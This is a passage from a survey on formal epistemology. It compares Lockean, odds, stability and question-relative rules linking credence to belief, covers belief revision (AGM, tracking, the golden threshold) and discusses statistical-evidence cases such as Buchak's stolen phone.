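Flaminio and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a person with closed Lockean beliefs can leave open. If her strongest belief S contains n possibilities, each is more probable than everything outside S combined, so her credence in S must be above n/(n + 1). This bound is 0.8 for four possibilities and 0.99 for 99. Someone who keeps the Lockean thesis and closure by considering only credences with a step can therefore hold beliefs about coarse questions without being nearly certain of them, but must be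 almost certain of her beliefs about fine ones.

### How often each rule gives any belief at all

A rule that hardly ever permits belief in anything uncertain is not much better than one that requires certainty. Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argued that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott followed this up with a larger comparison, asking how often a randomly chosen probability function gives at least one belief with a probability below 1.

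For three or four possibilities, one can calculate the share exactly. Every probability function on three possibilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, and on four to a point in a tetrahedron, so the share is the fraction of the area or volume where the rule gives such a belief. With more possibilities the shapes become too complicated. Douven and Rott therefore drew at least a million probability functions at random for each number of possibilities, with no region favoured over another, and counted. Their results for t = 0.9 include these:

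| Number of possibilities | Lockean | Odds | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The Lockean figures must reach 1 because, with more than ten possibilities, at least one has a probability below 0.1, and at t = 0.9 a person believes that it is not the actual one. The odds rule's figures reach 1 with slightly more possibilities, as the gap between the most and least probable widens. Douven and Rott did not test the question-relative rule. Under that rule, a person rules out the least probable answer whenever the probabilities of the others total at least t. This is the same as the Lockean condition except when answers tie, which practically never happens in random draws, so the rule's column would match the Lockean one.

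The share for stability falls as the number of possibilities grows, and Douven and Rott prove that it levels off at or slightly above (1 − t)/t. That is about 0.11 at t = 0.9 and about 0.01 at t = 0.99. It levels off there because success depends almost entirely on the two least probable possibilities. With a thousand possibilities and t = 0.9, 96 per cent of the successes were cases where the least probable possibility had less than a ninth of the probability of the second least probable. When there are many possibilities, the lowest probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the second lowest, so this happens roughly one time in nine. Even then, a person can usually believe only that the least likely possibility is not the actual one.

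Even for the rules that do well, a share of 1.00 does not mean that people end up with many useful beliefs, because ruling out just one of a thousand possibilities counts as a success. The Lockean column also counts beliefs that may be inconsistent.

The random draws are a bigger worry. Douven and Rott defend them by arguing that, before we know anything about a rational person, her credences are no more likely to lie in one region than in another. But people usually form beliefs after investigating, and evidence tends to concentrate their credences. In a random draw with a thousand possibilities, the most probable one gets less than 1 per cent on average. Maya gives the café 0.90, and under every rule she may believe that the umbrella is there. The study therefore probably makes the stability rule look more sceptical than it would be about questions we have investigated.

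The rule leads to scepticism even in some simple cases, though. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and Maya wonders how many flips this will take. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any number k, the probability that it will take more than k flips equals the probability that it will take k, so no set of the form "at most k flips" is stable. The rule doesn't even let her believe that the coin will land heads within the first hundred flips. A biased coin doesn't help much, because the ratio between the total probability of what she would rule out and the probability of the least likely possibility she would keep is the same for every k. The rule therefore lets her believe either that the coin will land heads on the first flip or nothing about the number. Goodman and Salow, who credit the point to Kelly and Lin, regard this as a strong objection, and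 it is hard to disagree. At t = 0.99, both their rule and the odds rule have her believe that seven flips of the fair coin will be enough.

Even if full stability is rare, one can measure how close a belief comes to it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) does this for twelve AI language models. It scores each statement a model treats as true by testing it against the other statements the model does not treat as false. The score is the share of those other statements for which the first statement's estimated probability, conditional on the other, stays above a threshold. In 30 of 36 comparisons among statements with similar probabilities, those with lower scores shifted more on average when a user challenged them, but in most of the 36 the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

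### How finely to divide the possibilities

Each rule gives different beliefs when we divide the same possibilities differently. In the trick deck case, suppose the person holding the cards asks only whether the deck is fair. The probability that it is fair is 0.90 and the probability that it isn't is 0.10, so under the odds rule she should believe that it is fair. Earlier, when she also asked which card she would draw, the same rule required her to believe that it was not fair.

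Goodman and Salow give a more ordinary example, in which Maya is about to flip a fair coin 100 times. If she asks what the exact sequence of heads and tails will be, all the sequences are equally probable and none of the three rules lets her believe anything about the result. If she asks whether there will be more than 90 heads, they all have her believe that there won't. If she asks how many heads there will be, they give different ranges. At t = 0.8 she believes that the number will be

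- from 44 to 56 under the question-relative rule,
- from 42 to 58 under the odds rule,
- from 10 to 90 under the stability rule.

The question about sequences is the most detailed, and she could work out the answers to the others from an answer to it. But if she asks it, she loses every belief about the outcome.

Leitgeb accepts this dependence. He takes possibilities to be the alternatives that matter to a person in a context, rather than complete descriptions of the world, and these may be few. Somebody interested in whether three claims are true needs at most eight. Douven and Rott reply that even with eight possibilities, the stability rule leads to far more scepticism than its rivals. At t = 0.9 it gives an uncertain belief in 13 per cent of random cases, against 87 per cent for the odds rule. Douven and Rott also doubt that real questions involve so few possibilities. One study tried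 to predict dementia from six factors, each with three levels, and describing the combinations takes 1,458 possibilities. If a person's whole stock of beliefs matters, far more are needed. By one estimate people eventually know about a million things, and a million independent claims would need 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possibilities.

A disagreement about what a belief is underlies the numbers. Douven and Rott think of beliefs as lasting states, most of which sit in long-term memory while we attend to something else. They say it would be absurd for a person to believe something that contradicts her firm convictions merely because those convictions are not on her mind. Someone who excuses a contradiction by saying that the context has changed strikes them as spineless. They make the same complaint about Lin and Kelly's theory, but add that if closure requires dependence on context, the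 odds rule gains more from that dependence than the stability rule does.

Goodman and Salow partly answer this. They think that when we say what people believe, we usually have in mind the question under discussion, so it is our descriptions of belief that shift. How bad the contradictions can get depends on the rule. Under the question-relative and stability rules, a person's credence in each of her beliefs is at least t. If t is above one half, no two of her beliefs can contradict each other, even when they concern different questions. At t = 0.8, inconsistency takes at least five beliefs, just as it does under the Lockean rule. The lottery paradox never arises within one question, but it can still arise across Maya's questions if she asks about each ticket separately. The odds rule doesn't guarantee a credence of at least t in each belief, so it can have someone believe that a deck is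 fair when she asks one question and that it is a trick deck when she asks another.

Staffel uses the choice of division to attack the stability rule more directly. She asks whether the rule can satisfy two constraints much like Nelkin's, one against believing that a lottery ticket will lose and one against believing anything on purely statistical evidence. The rule satisfies the first if each ticket's winning counts as a separate possibility, but not if Maya asks only whether ticket 1 will win. As Staffel notes, Leitgeb can reply that some divisions are more natural than others and that the natural one for a lottery lists every ticket.

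Staffel tests the constraint on statistical evidence with a well-known case in which a bus hit your car during the night. In one version, your only evidence is that 90 per cent of the buses in the area are blue and the rest red. In the other, half are blue and half red, and a witness who is 90 per cent reliable says that the bus was blue. Your credence that it was blue is 0.9 in both, but many people, including Lara Buchak, think that you should believe it only in the second. If there are 100 buses and we list each separately, the first version is like a fair lottery, so under the stability rule you suspend judgement, as Buchak thinks you should.

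With the same list, the rule gives the wrong verdict about the witness. Each of the 50 blue buses now has a probability of 0.018 and each of the 50 red ones 0.002. The red buses total 0.10, far more than a quarter of 0.018, so at t = 0.8 the proposition that the bus was blue is not stable, and under the rule you should again suspend judgement. A defender of the rule could list the buses in the first version and only the two colours in the second, but then the choice of list, not stability, would explain why the witness makes a difference. This supports Staffel's conclusion that either Leitgeb's theory is not about the ordinary notion of belief, or it needs extra constraints that leave stability with nothing to explain.

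The other two rules do better here. With all 100 buses listed in both versions, under both rules you suspend judgement on the statistics alone and believe the witness, because the testimony makes each red bus a ninth as probable as each blue one. But the rules depend on how probability is spread over the buses, not on the kind of evidence behind it. For example, suppose ticket 1 in a lottery has a probability of 0.001 of winning and the other 99 tickets share the rest equally. At t = 0.8, Maya believes under all three rules that ticket 1 will lose, even with every ticket listed, although her evidence is as statistical as before.

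## Keeping beliefs and credences in step when evidence arrives

When the café owner rings to say that the umbrella isn't there, Maya needs new beliefs as well as new credences. She can form the new beliefs by conditionalizing on the news and then applying her rule for belief to the resulting credences. Or she can revise her old beliefs directly, using logic to work out what the news rules out and what she can still believe.

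If the two routes always led to the same beliefs, she could reason with her beliefs from day to day and ignore her credences. Otherwise, beliefs that fit her credences this morning may no longer fit them after one phone call.

### Revising beliefs by logic

AGM revision, the standard theory of the direct route, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with beliefs that are consistent and closed. Someone who learns E should come to believe E, keep her beliefs consistent and closed, and otherwise change them as little as possible. Two of the theory's postulates spell out the last part:

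- Inclusion: after learning E, she believes nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs together with E.
- Preservation: if E is consistent with her old beliefs, she keeps all of them.

When E is consistent with what she believes, these postulates and closure determine her new beliefs, which are exactly the logical consequences of her old beliefs together with E. She has to choose what to give up only when E contradicts her beliefs, as the café owner's news did.

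Preservation is correct for certainties but can fail for beliefs with a credence below 1. Gärdenfors showed in 1986 that if people believe only what has a credence of 1, conditionalizing and then reading the beliefs off the new credences satisfies all the basic AGM postulates. The failure for less certain beliefs is surprising, since news that doesn't contradict a belief seems to give no reason to drop it.

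### How the Lockean rule breaks Preservation

Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, compare AGM with Lockean revision, under which a person who learns E believes exactly the propositions whose credence given E is at least a threshold t. In their main example, someone is about to draw one object from an urn that holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Her threshold is 0.85, so her only uncertain belief about the object's colour and shape is that it won't be a red square (credence 0.9).

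She then learns that the object is red. This is consistent with her belief that the object isn't a red square, but her credence in that belief falls to 2/3, so under Lockean revision she gives it up. Under AGM revision she keeps it and concludes that the object is a circle, although a third of the red objects are squares.

AGM's verdict is hard to accept here. She believed that the object wouldn't be a red square largely because most of the objects are black, and the news has removed that reason without contradicting the belief. The lottery paradox can't explain the failure, because her beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after the draw.

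Lockean revision does satisfy Inclusion. A person's credence that either E is false or X is true is never lower than her credence in X given E. So if she believes X after learning E, she already believed that either E is false or X is true, and X follows from that belief and E. Therefore, if her beliefs are closed and the evidence is consistent with them, AGM revision always gives her more beliefs than Lockean revision when the two methods disagree. Shear and Fitelson call AGM revision the more "epistemically risk-seeking" of the two.

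Under Lockean revision, someone can even lose a belief by learning something she already believed. Suppose Maya's credences are 0.6 for the café, 0.2 for the bus and 0.2 for the office, and that t is 0.8. She believes that the umbrella isn't on the bus and that it isn't at the office. The bus company then tells her it isn't on the bus. Her credence in the office rises to 0.25, so her credence that the umbrella isn't there falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and she stops believing it.

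There is a limit to how far a credence can fall in this way. Suppose she believes both E and X. Her credence that X is false is at most 1 − t, so her credence that E is true and X is false is also at most 1 − t. When she learns E, she divides that figure by her credence in E, which is at least t. Her new credence that X is false is therefore at most (1 − t)/t, and

Pr(X | E) ≥ 1 − (1 − t)/t = (2t − 1)/t.

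At t = 0.8 the limit is 0.75, so Maya's case is the worst possible at that threshold. The limit is about 0.947 at t = 0.95 and about 0.9899 at t = 0.99, so when people with high thresholds lose such beliefs, their credence falls only slightly below the threshold.

If Maya's beliefs had been closed, she could not have lost any of them by learning another. She would have believed the conjunction of E and X, so her credence in it would have been at least t, and her credence in X given E cannot be lower than her credence in the conjunction. In the urn case, by contrast, the person didn't already believe that the object would be red.

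### The golden threshold

With a low enough threshold, learning that one of her beliefs is true can make Maya disbelieve another. Suppose t is 0.6 and her credences are 0.2 that the umbrella is at the café, 0.4 that it's on the bus and 0.4 that it's at the office. She believes that it isn't on the bus and that it isn't at the office, with a credence of 0.6 in each. When she learns that it isn't on the bus, her credence that it's at the office rises to 2/3, so she now believes that it is there, though she previously believed that it wasn't.

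For this to happen, her credence in X has to fall to 1 − t or below. It cannot fall that far if the limit just derived is above 1 − t, that is, if

(2t − 1)/t > 1 − t.

Multiplying by t and collecting terms gives t² + t − 1 > 0, which holds when t is above (√5 − 1)/2, the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618). A Lockean who wants to rule out such reversals needs a threshold above this number.

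The same number comes up when a person whose beliefs are closed learns E, which she neither believed nor disbelieved. Suppose she then loses her belief in X, as happened with the urn. Her credence in E and X together must have been above 1 − t. Otherwise she would have believed that they weren't both true, and with her belief in X this would have committed her to denying E. But it must also have been below t², because her credence in E and her credence in X given E were both below t. So she can lose X only if 1 − t is less than t², which is the same inequality as before. At thresholds up to 0.618, Lockean revision of closed beliefs therefore obeys Preservation.

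Shear and Fitelson offer 0.618 as an answer to the complaint that every threshold between one half and 1 is arbitrary. The number is not arbitrary, but it marks a boundary between two kinds of behaviour and does not establish how much confidence belief requires. The thresholds philosophers have proposed, from 0.72 to 0.99, are all above it. At those levels the Lockean avoids reversals of this kind but must give up Preservation.

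### The review argument

Leitgeb's *The Review Paradox* (2013) argues for closure from the principle that learning a proposition one already believes should leave one's beliefs unchanged. The paper gives four versions of the argument, as a sequel to the preface paradox. Suppose an author believes two claims in her book, A and B.

1. A reviewer checks A and establishes that it is true. She believed A already, so her beliefs don't change, and she still believes B.
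2. A second reviewer establishes B. She believed that too, so again her beliefs don't change.
3. She is now certain of both claims, so she is certain of their conjunction and believes it.
4. Her beliefs are the same as they were before the reviews, so she must have believed the conjunction all along.

The argument works for any two beliefs, so anyone who accepts the principle has to accept that belief is closed under conjunction. *The Review Paradox* concludes that people who give up closure face a "serious diachronic deficit", a problem about change over time, as well as the problem about beliefs held at a single time.

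A Lockean will reject the principle. If the author's credence in A is 0.99, the first review raises it to 1, so she has learned something even though she already believed A. Shear and Fitelson make this reply on behalf of Lockean revision, and the longer preface case supports it. An author who makes 100 independent claims starts with a credence of 0.99 in each but only 0.37 in the whole book. Her credence in the whole book rises as reviewers confirm one claim after another. Once they have confirmed 95 claims, it reaches 0.951, which is enough for belief at t = 0.95. It is sensible that she now believes the whole book when she didn't at the start, even though each review only confirmed something she already believed.

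A drawback of the reply is that two authors could have all the same beliefs and yet respond differently to the same review, because one of them has had more of her claims confirmed. A Lockean therefore can't work out how someone should change her beliefs by looking at those beliefs alone.

Even some people who accept closure reject the principle. Goodman and Salow, for example, describe an onlooker who, with a belief threshold of t = 0.99, believes that a fair coin will land heads within seven flips. If she leaves the room and later hears that seven flips were enough, her credence that six were enough rises to 126/127, or about 0.992, so she believes that too. She has formed a new belief by learning something she already believed, and this seems right. Her earlier belief was an educated guess, and now that it has become evidence, she can make a further guess. So the review argument is unlikely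 to persuade anyone who doubts closure, and not everyone who accepts closure can use its main premise.

### Tracking

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave the demand that the two routes agree a name and a precise form. A rule for belief, together with a method for revising beliefs, has the tracking property if the following always give the same result for any E with a credence above 0:

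- forming beliefs from one's credences and then revising those beliefs by E,
- conditionalizing one's credences on E and then forming beliefs from them.

Tracking is trivial to achieve if we define the revised beliefs as whatever the rule yields after conditionalizing. But then Maya has to go back to her credences every time she learns something, and her beliefs play no part in the reasoning. The interesting problem is to find a revision method that achieves tracking without using the probabilities.

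The problem would be worth solving because rules that ignore it can give very odd results. Suppose we close Lockean beliefs by adding whatever follows from them. Let t be 0.75, and let Maya's credences about where her umbrella is be 0.5 for the café, 0.25 for the bus and 0.25 for the office. She believes that it isn't on the bus and that it isn't at the office, so she also believes that it is at the café. She then learns that it isn't on the bus. Her credence that it is at the café rises to 2/3, but her credence that it isn't at the office falls to 2/3, which is below the threshold. Without that premise, she gives up her belief that the umbrella is at the café, even though all she learned was something that belief entailed.

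### Why AGM revision cannot track

Lin and Kelly prove that no sensible rule tracks conditionalization if its revision method obeys both Inclusion and Preservation, provided that the question has at least three possible answers. By "sensible" they mean four things:

- The rule never produces inconsistent beliefs.
- For each answer, there is a whole region of credences, and not just scattered points, at which a person believes it.
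- There is also a region at which her strongest belief leaves several answers open.
- If she believes an answer, she would still believe it if her credences moved in a straight line towards certainty in it.

These are mild conditions, and Lin and Kelly know of no proposed rule that violates any of them.

A numerical example illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose that when only two places are left, Maya believes the umbrella is at the more likely one if her credence that it is there is above 0.8, and otherwise suspends judgement. Suppose also that her credences are 0.6 for the café, 0.3 for the bus and 0.1 for the office, and that her rule tracks and obeys both postulates.

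1. If she learned that the umbrella isn't on the bus, her credence in the café would be 6/7, or about 0.86, and she would believe that it is at the café. By Inclusion, this must follow from the news and what she believes now. So she already believes that it isn't at the office.
2. If she learned instead that it isn't at the café, her credence in the bus would be 0.75, and she would suspend judgement between the bus and the office.
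3. Suppose her present beliefs leave the bus open. Learning that the umbrella isn't at the café would then be consistent with them. By Preservation she would go on believing that it isn't at the office, and she would conclude that it is on the bus. But by step 2 she would suspend judgement. So her beliefs don't leave the bus open, and she already believes that the umbrella is at the café.
4. Now let her learn that it isn't at the office. This is consistent with her beliefs, so by Preservation she still believes that it is at the café. But only two places are left and her credence in the café is 2/3, so she should suspend judgement.

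The same contradiction arises if the café is only slightly more probable than the bus. With credences in the ratio 4.1 to 3.9 to 1, the café beats the office by just enough for belief and the bus falls just short, so the same four steps apply. Maya would have to believe that the umbrella is at the café with a credence of 0.5125. Whenever two answers are left, she would have to believe one of them at all but perhaps one ratio of their credences. Lin and Kelly extend this to the full set of answers and show that she would almost never suspend judgement about anything, which violates the third condition.

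A sensible rule that tracks must therefore break either Preservation or Inclusion. The odds rule breaks Preservation, and the stability rule breaks Inclusion.

### Tracking without Preservation

Lin and Kelly argue that Preservation was never plausible for uncertain beliefs. In their example you have two friends, Nogot and Havit, and you know that at most one of them owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys and a driving licence. Suppose your credences are 0.70 that Nogot owns one, 0.20 that Havit does and 0.10 that neither does. Under the odds rule with t = 0.8, you rule out "neither" because it is only a seventh as probable as Nogot's owning one, so you believe that one of them owns a Ford.

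Then you discover that Nogot was only pretending. This is consistent with your belief, since Havit might still own one. But nearly all your reason for the belief concerned Nogot, and your credences are now 2/3 for Havit and 1/3 for neither. You should surely suspend judgement, and under the odds rule you do.

You could have reached the same result without the credences. Say that one answer is more plausible than another if it is more than four times as probable. Nogot's owning a Ford is then more plausible than neither owning one, but Havit's owning one is neither more nor less plausible than the other two. To revise your beliefs, you keep each answer compatible with the evidence unless another compatible answer is more plausible. At the start, this leaves Nogot and Havit. Once the evidence rules out Nogot, no remaining answer is more plausible than "neither", so you no longer rule it out.

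Yoav Shoham proposed this method of revision in 1987 without connecting it to probability. It tracks conditionalization when the plausibility order comes from odds, because conditionalizing never changes the ratio between two answers that survive the evidence. The method doesn't need the full probabilities, and the order can't encode them, since three answers have only nineteen possible orders but infinitely many credence functions. AGM revision needs a stricter order, in which the answers form layers and every answer in a higher layer is more plausible than every answer in a lower one. Havit's position in the example doesn't fit into any such layers.

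Lin and Kelly also prove a converse, that a rule must compare answers by their odds if it uses Shoham's method, tracks conditionalization, and meets the condition about credences that move towards certainty. Anyone who wants to revise beliefs with a plausibility order and keep them in step with conditionalization therefore has little choice about which order to use.

### Tracking without Inclusion

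Leitgeb's stability rule seems well suited to AGM revision. For any credence function, the stable propositions are nested. A person who learns E can take the smallest one compatible with E, add E to it, and believe whatever follows. This method obeys all the AGM postulates, so by the theorem it can't track conditionalization. Leitgeb proved half of what tracking requires: a person who revises this way never ends up with a belief that she would lack after conditionalizing and applying the stability rule again, though she may lack some that she would have.

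His later, more permissive theory requires only that a person's strongest belief be stable, and AGM revision always satisfies this requirement. But Mierzewski explains that the threshold for belief may then have to change. In the urn example, the person starts with a credence of 0.9 in her strongest belief. If she learns that the object is red and concludes by AGM revision that it is a circle, her credence in that conclusion is only 2/3, so she must now count 2/3 as enough for belief. Mierzewski sees no clear reason for this change unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

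The permissive theory doesn't even require her to keep the old belief. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that the stability of her beliefs at one time doesn't fully settle which of them she should keep after learning something new. If a belief is stable and she learns something compatible with all her beliefs, her credence in that belief stays high, so she can't come to believe the opposite, but she might stop believing it. In the urn example, she could conclude that the object is a circle or believe only that it is red, and her beliefs would be stable either way.

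Mierzewski takes the other course and keeps the original stability rule. Maya conditionalizes, applies the rule again, and accepts whatever pattern of revision results. This tracks by definition and also satisfies Preservation, but it breaks Inclusion. Suppose she can't remember whether she had lunch at the café or the canteen, and she left her umbrella either there or on the bus home. Her credences are:

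| | Left it at lunch | Left it on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch at the café | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Lunch at the canteen | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With t = 0.8, the only stable proposition is that one of the four possibilities is actual, so she believes only what she is certain of. If she learns that she went to the café, her credence that she left the umbrella there rises to 0.82, and she believes it. If she learns that she went to the canteen, her credence that she left it there rises to 0.89, and she believes that. Either way, she will believe that the umbrella isn't on the bus, yet she doesn't believe this now, although her credence in it is already 0.85. She therefore can't reason by cases, which is a serious handicap for anyone who hopes to reason with beliefs alone. Under the odds rule, she believes from the start that the umbrella isn't on the bus.

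The main result of Mierzewski's 2025 paper is a representation theorem for this kind of revision. It concerns lists that give, for every E that Maya might learn, the strongest proposition she would then believe. Assuming a finite number of possibilities, the theorem identifies exactly which lists can come from some credence function by conditionalizing and applying the stability rule. Its conditions don't involve probabilities, so in one sense it supplies the missing description of the direct route, one that doesn't refer to the route through credences.

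The conditions are complicated, however. No plausibility order on the possibilities can generate these lists. The theorem relies instead on a variant of Dana Scott's cancellation axioms, which apply to comparisons among several propositions at once and rule out patterns that no assignment of probabilities could produce. Mierzewski acknowledges that such conditions can be seen as implicitly containing some of the probabilistic structure. Checking them seems unlikely to be easier for Maya than working with her credences.

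### A rigged lottery

The choice between the odds rule and Leitgeb's AGM method looks uncomfortable in a lottery with eleven tickets, rigged so that ticket 1 is five times as likely to win as any other. Ticket 1 has a 1/3 chance of winning, and each of the others has a 1/15 chance. Suppose Maya is told that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Her credence that ticket 1 won rises to 5/6, and at t = 0.8 both the odds rule and the stability rule let her believe that it did. The same would be true with any of tickets 3 to 11 in place of ticket 2.

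If she revises her beliefs using a plausibility order on the tickets, she can match these results only by treating ticket 1 as more plausible than every other ticket. She must then believe, before hearing anything, that ticket 1 will win, although it will probably lose. The odds rule has this consequence.

The odds rule makes Maya's beliefs track her credences, but it also gives her improbable beliefs. Leitgeb's AGM method avoids those. The only stable set of tickets is all eleven, so she begins with no belief about which will win. But her beliefs then fail to track her credences when she hears that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2. Under this method she can only add that information and suspend judgement between the two, although her credences have moved far enough to support belief in ticket 1.

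A defender of either approach could respond by ordering every proposition about the lottery, including disjunctions such as "ticket 3 or ticket 4 will win". Ticket 1 can then be more plausible than each of its rivals without being more plausible than all of them together. This makes tracking compatible with requiring a credence of at least one half for belief. But Maya then has to keep a much larger order in her head, because eleven tickets generate 2,048 propositions.

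### Weaker principles

Even if Preservation fails, weaker versions of it might hold. Goodman and Salow compare several rules on five principles, which differ in what a person already thinks about E and in how her beliefs may change when she learns E. A person reverses a belief when she goes from believing something to believing its negation. The table assumes that evidence changes the relative probability of two answers only by ruling one of them out.

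| On learning E, she should | AGM | Lockean | Odds | Stability | Question-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lose no belief, if she didn't disbelieve E | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| reverse no belief, if she didn't disbelieve E | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gain no belief, if she already believed E | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| lose no belief, if she already believed E | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
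| reverse no belief, if she already believed E | Yes | If t > 0.618 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Lockean rule does badly because its beliefs need not be closed under logical consequence. Suppose Maya's credences for the umbrella's location are 0.78 for the café, 0.02 for the bus and 0.20 for the office. With a threshold of t = 0.8, she believes that it isn't at the office but has no belief about whether it is at the café. When she learns that it isn't at the café, her credence for the office rises to 0.91 and she reverses her belief. The evidence supports exactly this change, so the principle looks doubtful here.

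Goodman and Salow are willing to give up Preservation. In the coin example, each time the onlooker sees tails, she stops believing that the coin will land heads by the seventh flip and believes instead that it will land heads within the next seven. If she had to preserve her beliefs, then after six tails in a row she would still have to believe that the seventh flip would land heads.

The table's assumption often fails, because evidence may bear on a question without eliminating any of its answers. For example, a deck of cards is probably fair but may consist of 52 aces of spades. If the only question is whether the deck is fair, then under the question-relative rule with t = 0.85, the holder believes it is. She then draws the ace of spades. She had no view about which card she would draw, and a fair deck could have produced this one, but her credence that the deck is the trick one rises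 to just over 0.85, so she rightly reverses her belief.

A question detailed enough to include everything she might learn would prevent such reversals. But for somebody about to watch a hundred coin flips, that question is what the exact sequence will be, which leaves her with no beliefs about the result. Goodman and Salow therefore allow coarser questions and accept that reversals will sometimes happen.

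A harder case for the odds rule, which they take from Ian Hacking, involves someone holding one of 53 possible decks. One is a fair deck, with a probability of 1/5. Each of the others consists of a single card repeated 52 times, and these share the remaining 4/5 equally. The fair deck is thirteen times as probable as any particular trick deck, so at t = 0.75 the odds rule has her believe that her deck is fair. She then draws a card. The matching trick deck is now four times as probable as the fair one, so she believes that she is holding that trick deck. She could have predicted that any card would make her believe the deck wasn't fair, so it is hard to see in what sense she believed that it was. Under the question-relative rule this reversal can't happen if t is above one half.

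### Planning what to believe

Someone who doesn't insist on closure can defend Lockean revision by its accuracy. Shear and Fitelson argue from the premises that a person should conditionalize and that at any time she should have the beliefs with the highest expected accuracy, which are the ones with credences above her threshold. It follows that after learning E she should believe what was sufficiently probable given E. Rooyakkers thinks this argument is weaker than it could be because it takes conditionalization for granted. Most writers on the subject think accuracy can justify *planning* to conditionalize, but not actually conditionalizing once the evidence arrives.

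Rooyakkers therefore evaluates plans. A plan specifies what to believe for each piece of evidence that might arrive, and it is as accurate as the beliefs it would give the person in the actual circumstances. Before the café owner rings, Maya can ask whether, if she learns that the umbrella isn't at the café, she should believe it's on the bus. Her credence is 0.06 that it's on the bus and 0.04 that it's at the office. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −4, adding this belief to her plan changes the plan's expected score by 0.06 − 4 × 0.04 = −0.10, so she should leave it out.

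In general, adding X to the plan for E changes the expected score by

Pr(E and X)T + Pr(E and not X)F,

where T and F are again the scores for a true and a false belief. Dividing by Pr(E) gives Pr(X | E)T + (1 − Pr(X | E))F. This is the formula for a single belief at a single time, with the credence given E in place of the present credence, so it yields the same threshold, −F/(T − F). Rooyakkers concludes that a plan has the highest expected accuracy exactly when it includes every proposition whose credence given the evidence is above the threshold and none whose credence is below it.

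The proof gives non-belief a score of 0, as Dorst does, and the theorem holds with that scoring. But Rooyakkers misdescribes the scoring in the set-up by ignoring suspension and saying that a person who doesn't believe a proposition disbelieves it, and so scores T if it is false and F if it is true. The threshold would then be one half, whatever the values of T and F.

There is a betting argument for plans too. A rule against making bets at different times that together guarantee a loss would be too strict. Suppose Maya's threshold is 0.8 and she pays $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if the umbrella is at the café. After the phone call she believes that it isn't there, and she pays another $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if it is somewhere else. She has spent $1.60 and is certain to get back only $1, though all she did was change her mind for a good reason.

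Rooyakkers instead looks at Maya's present beliefs together with her plan, and treats the planned beliefs as bets that are off if the evidence doesn't arrive. Maya avoids a sure loss exactly when a single probability function fits both her present beliefs and her plan. As with Rothschild's result for beliefs at one time, that function need not be her own credence function. The accuracy theorem is more useful for deriving beliefs from credences, since it starts from the credences she actually has. But it covers only what Maya should plan before the phone rings, and she would need a further reason to stick to the plan once she has heard the news.

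## When high probability is the wrong kind of support

All the rules so far depend only on how confident a person is, not on what made her confident. Buchak (2014), in *Belief, credence, and norms*, argues that this is a mistake. In her best-known example, which Jackson quotes, you leave a seminar room to fetch a drink and return to find your phone gone. The only people in the room were Jake and Barbara, whom you hardly know. Suppose you also know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The odds are then 10 to 1 that Jake was the thief, so your credence should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Even so, Buchak and many others think you should not believe he did it.

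Now suppose both people in the room were men, Jake and Tom, so the statistic favours neither. A witness who is right 85 per cent of the time tells you she saw Jake take the phone. Your credence that he did it should be 0.85, which is lower than before, yet believing it seems much more reasonable.

No threshold can allow belief on the witness's word but not on the statistic, since any threshold low enough for the witness is low enough for the statistic. With t = 0.9, the Lockean, odds, stability and question-relative rules all instead support believing that it was Jake on the statistic and suspending judgement on the witness's word. Some of these rules give the right verdict about the buses if we list every bus separately, but here there are only two suspects to list. And if the witness were right ten times out of eleven, your credences about who did it would be the same in both cases.

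(The rest of your credences would still differ, since in one case you are certain that a witness spoke. But a rule could use this difference only if it treated propositions about witnesses specially, and neither logic nor probability marks them out.)

Buchak concludes that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, so no formal rule can derive a rational person's beliefs from her credences.

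Buchak adds an argument about blame. We normally blame people only for what we believe they did, and how much we blame them depends on how bad it was. If blame depended on credence instead, you would blame Jake a good deal and Barbara a tenth as much, although only one of them did anything. Someone who certainly stole a $50 phone would deserve the same blame as someone with a one in ten chance of having stolen a $500 bicycle. Requiring credence above some threshold before blaming anyone doesn't help, because your 0.91 credence that Jake did it would probably exceed it. If our ordinary practice of holding people responsible is sound, she argues, then even an ideally rational person needs beliefs as well as credences.

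This argument is less secure than the one about evidence. Someone who wants to do without belief could say that blame requires a high credence based on the right kind of evidence. This reply concedes that a high credence alone is not enough, but it does not add a second attitude. Either way, we need to know what the right kind of evidence is.

### Nothing to take back

Nelkin's answer is the causal or explanatory connection between belief and fact that she finds missing in the lottery. In her chapter of Douven's collection, she suggests checking for this connection by imagining finding out that the belief is false. For example, she had read in several places that the British parliament had postponed a vote on Theresa May's Brexit deal. If she had found out that the vote had gone ahead, she would have had to give up something she had been relying on, such as the assumption that the reporters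 knew what had happened. But someone who believes their lottery ticket will lose and then finds out that it won has nothing to give up, because the odds were what they thought and did make losing extremely probable.

The test also distinguishes the two versions of the theft. If Barbara confesses, men are still ten times as likely to steal phones, and you only have to revise your view of who did it. If Tom confesses, you also have to give up the assumption that the witness saw what she said she saw.

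*Nelkin on the lottery paradox* (2003) objects that Nelkin never showed her solution applies beyond lottery-like cases. She had criticised Laurence BonJour and Sharon Ryan for solutions that fitted lotteries too closely, and the paper argues that hers is no more general. The stolen phone case is at least a partial answer, because it is an everyday example in which many people have the same reaction.

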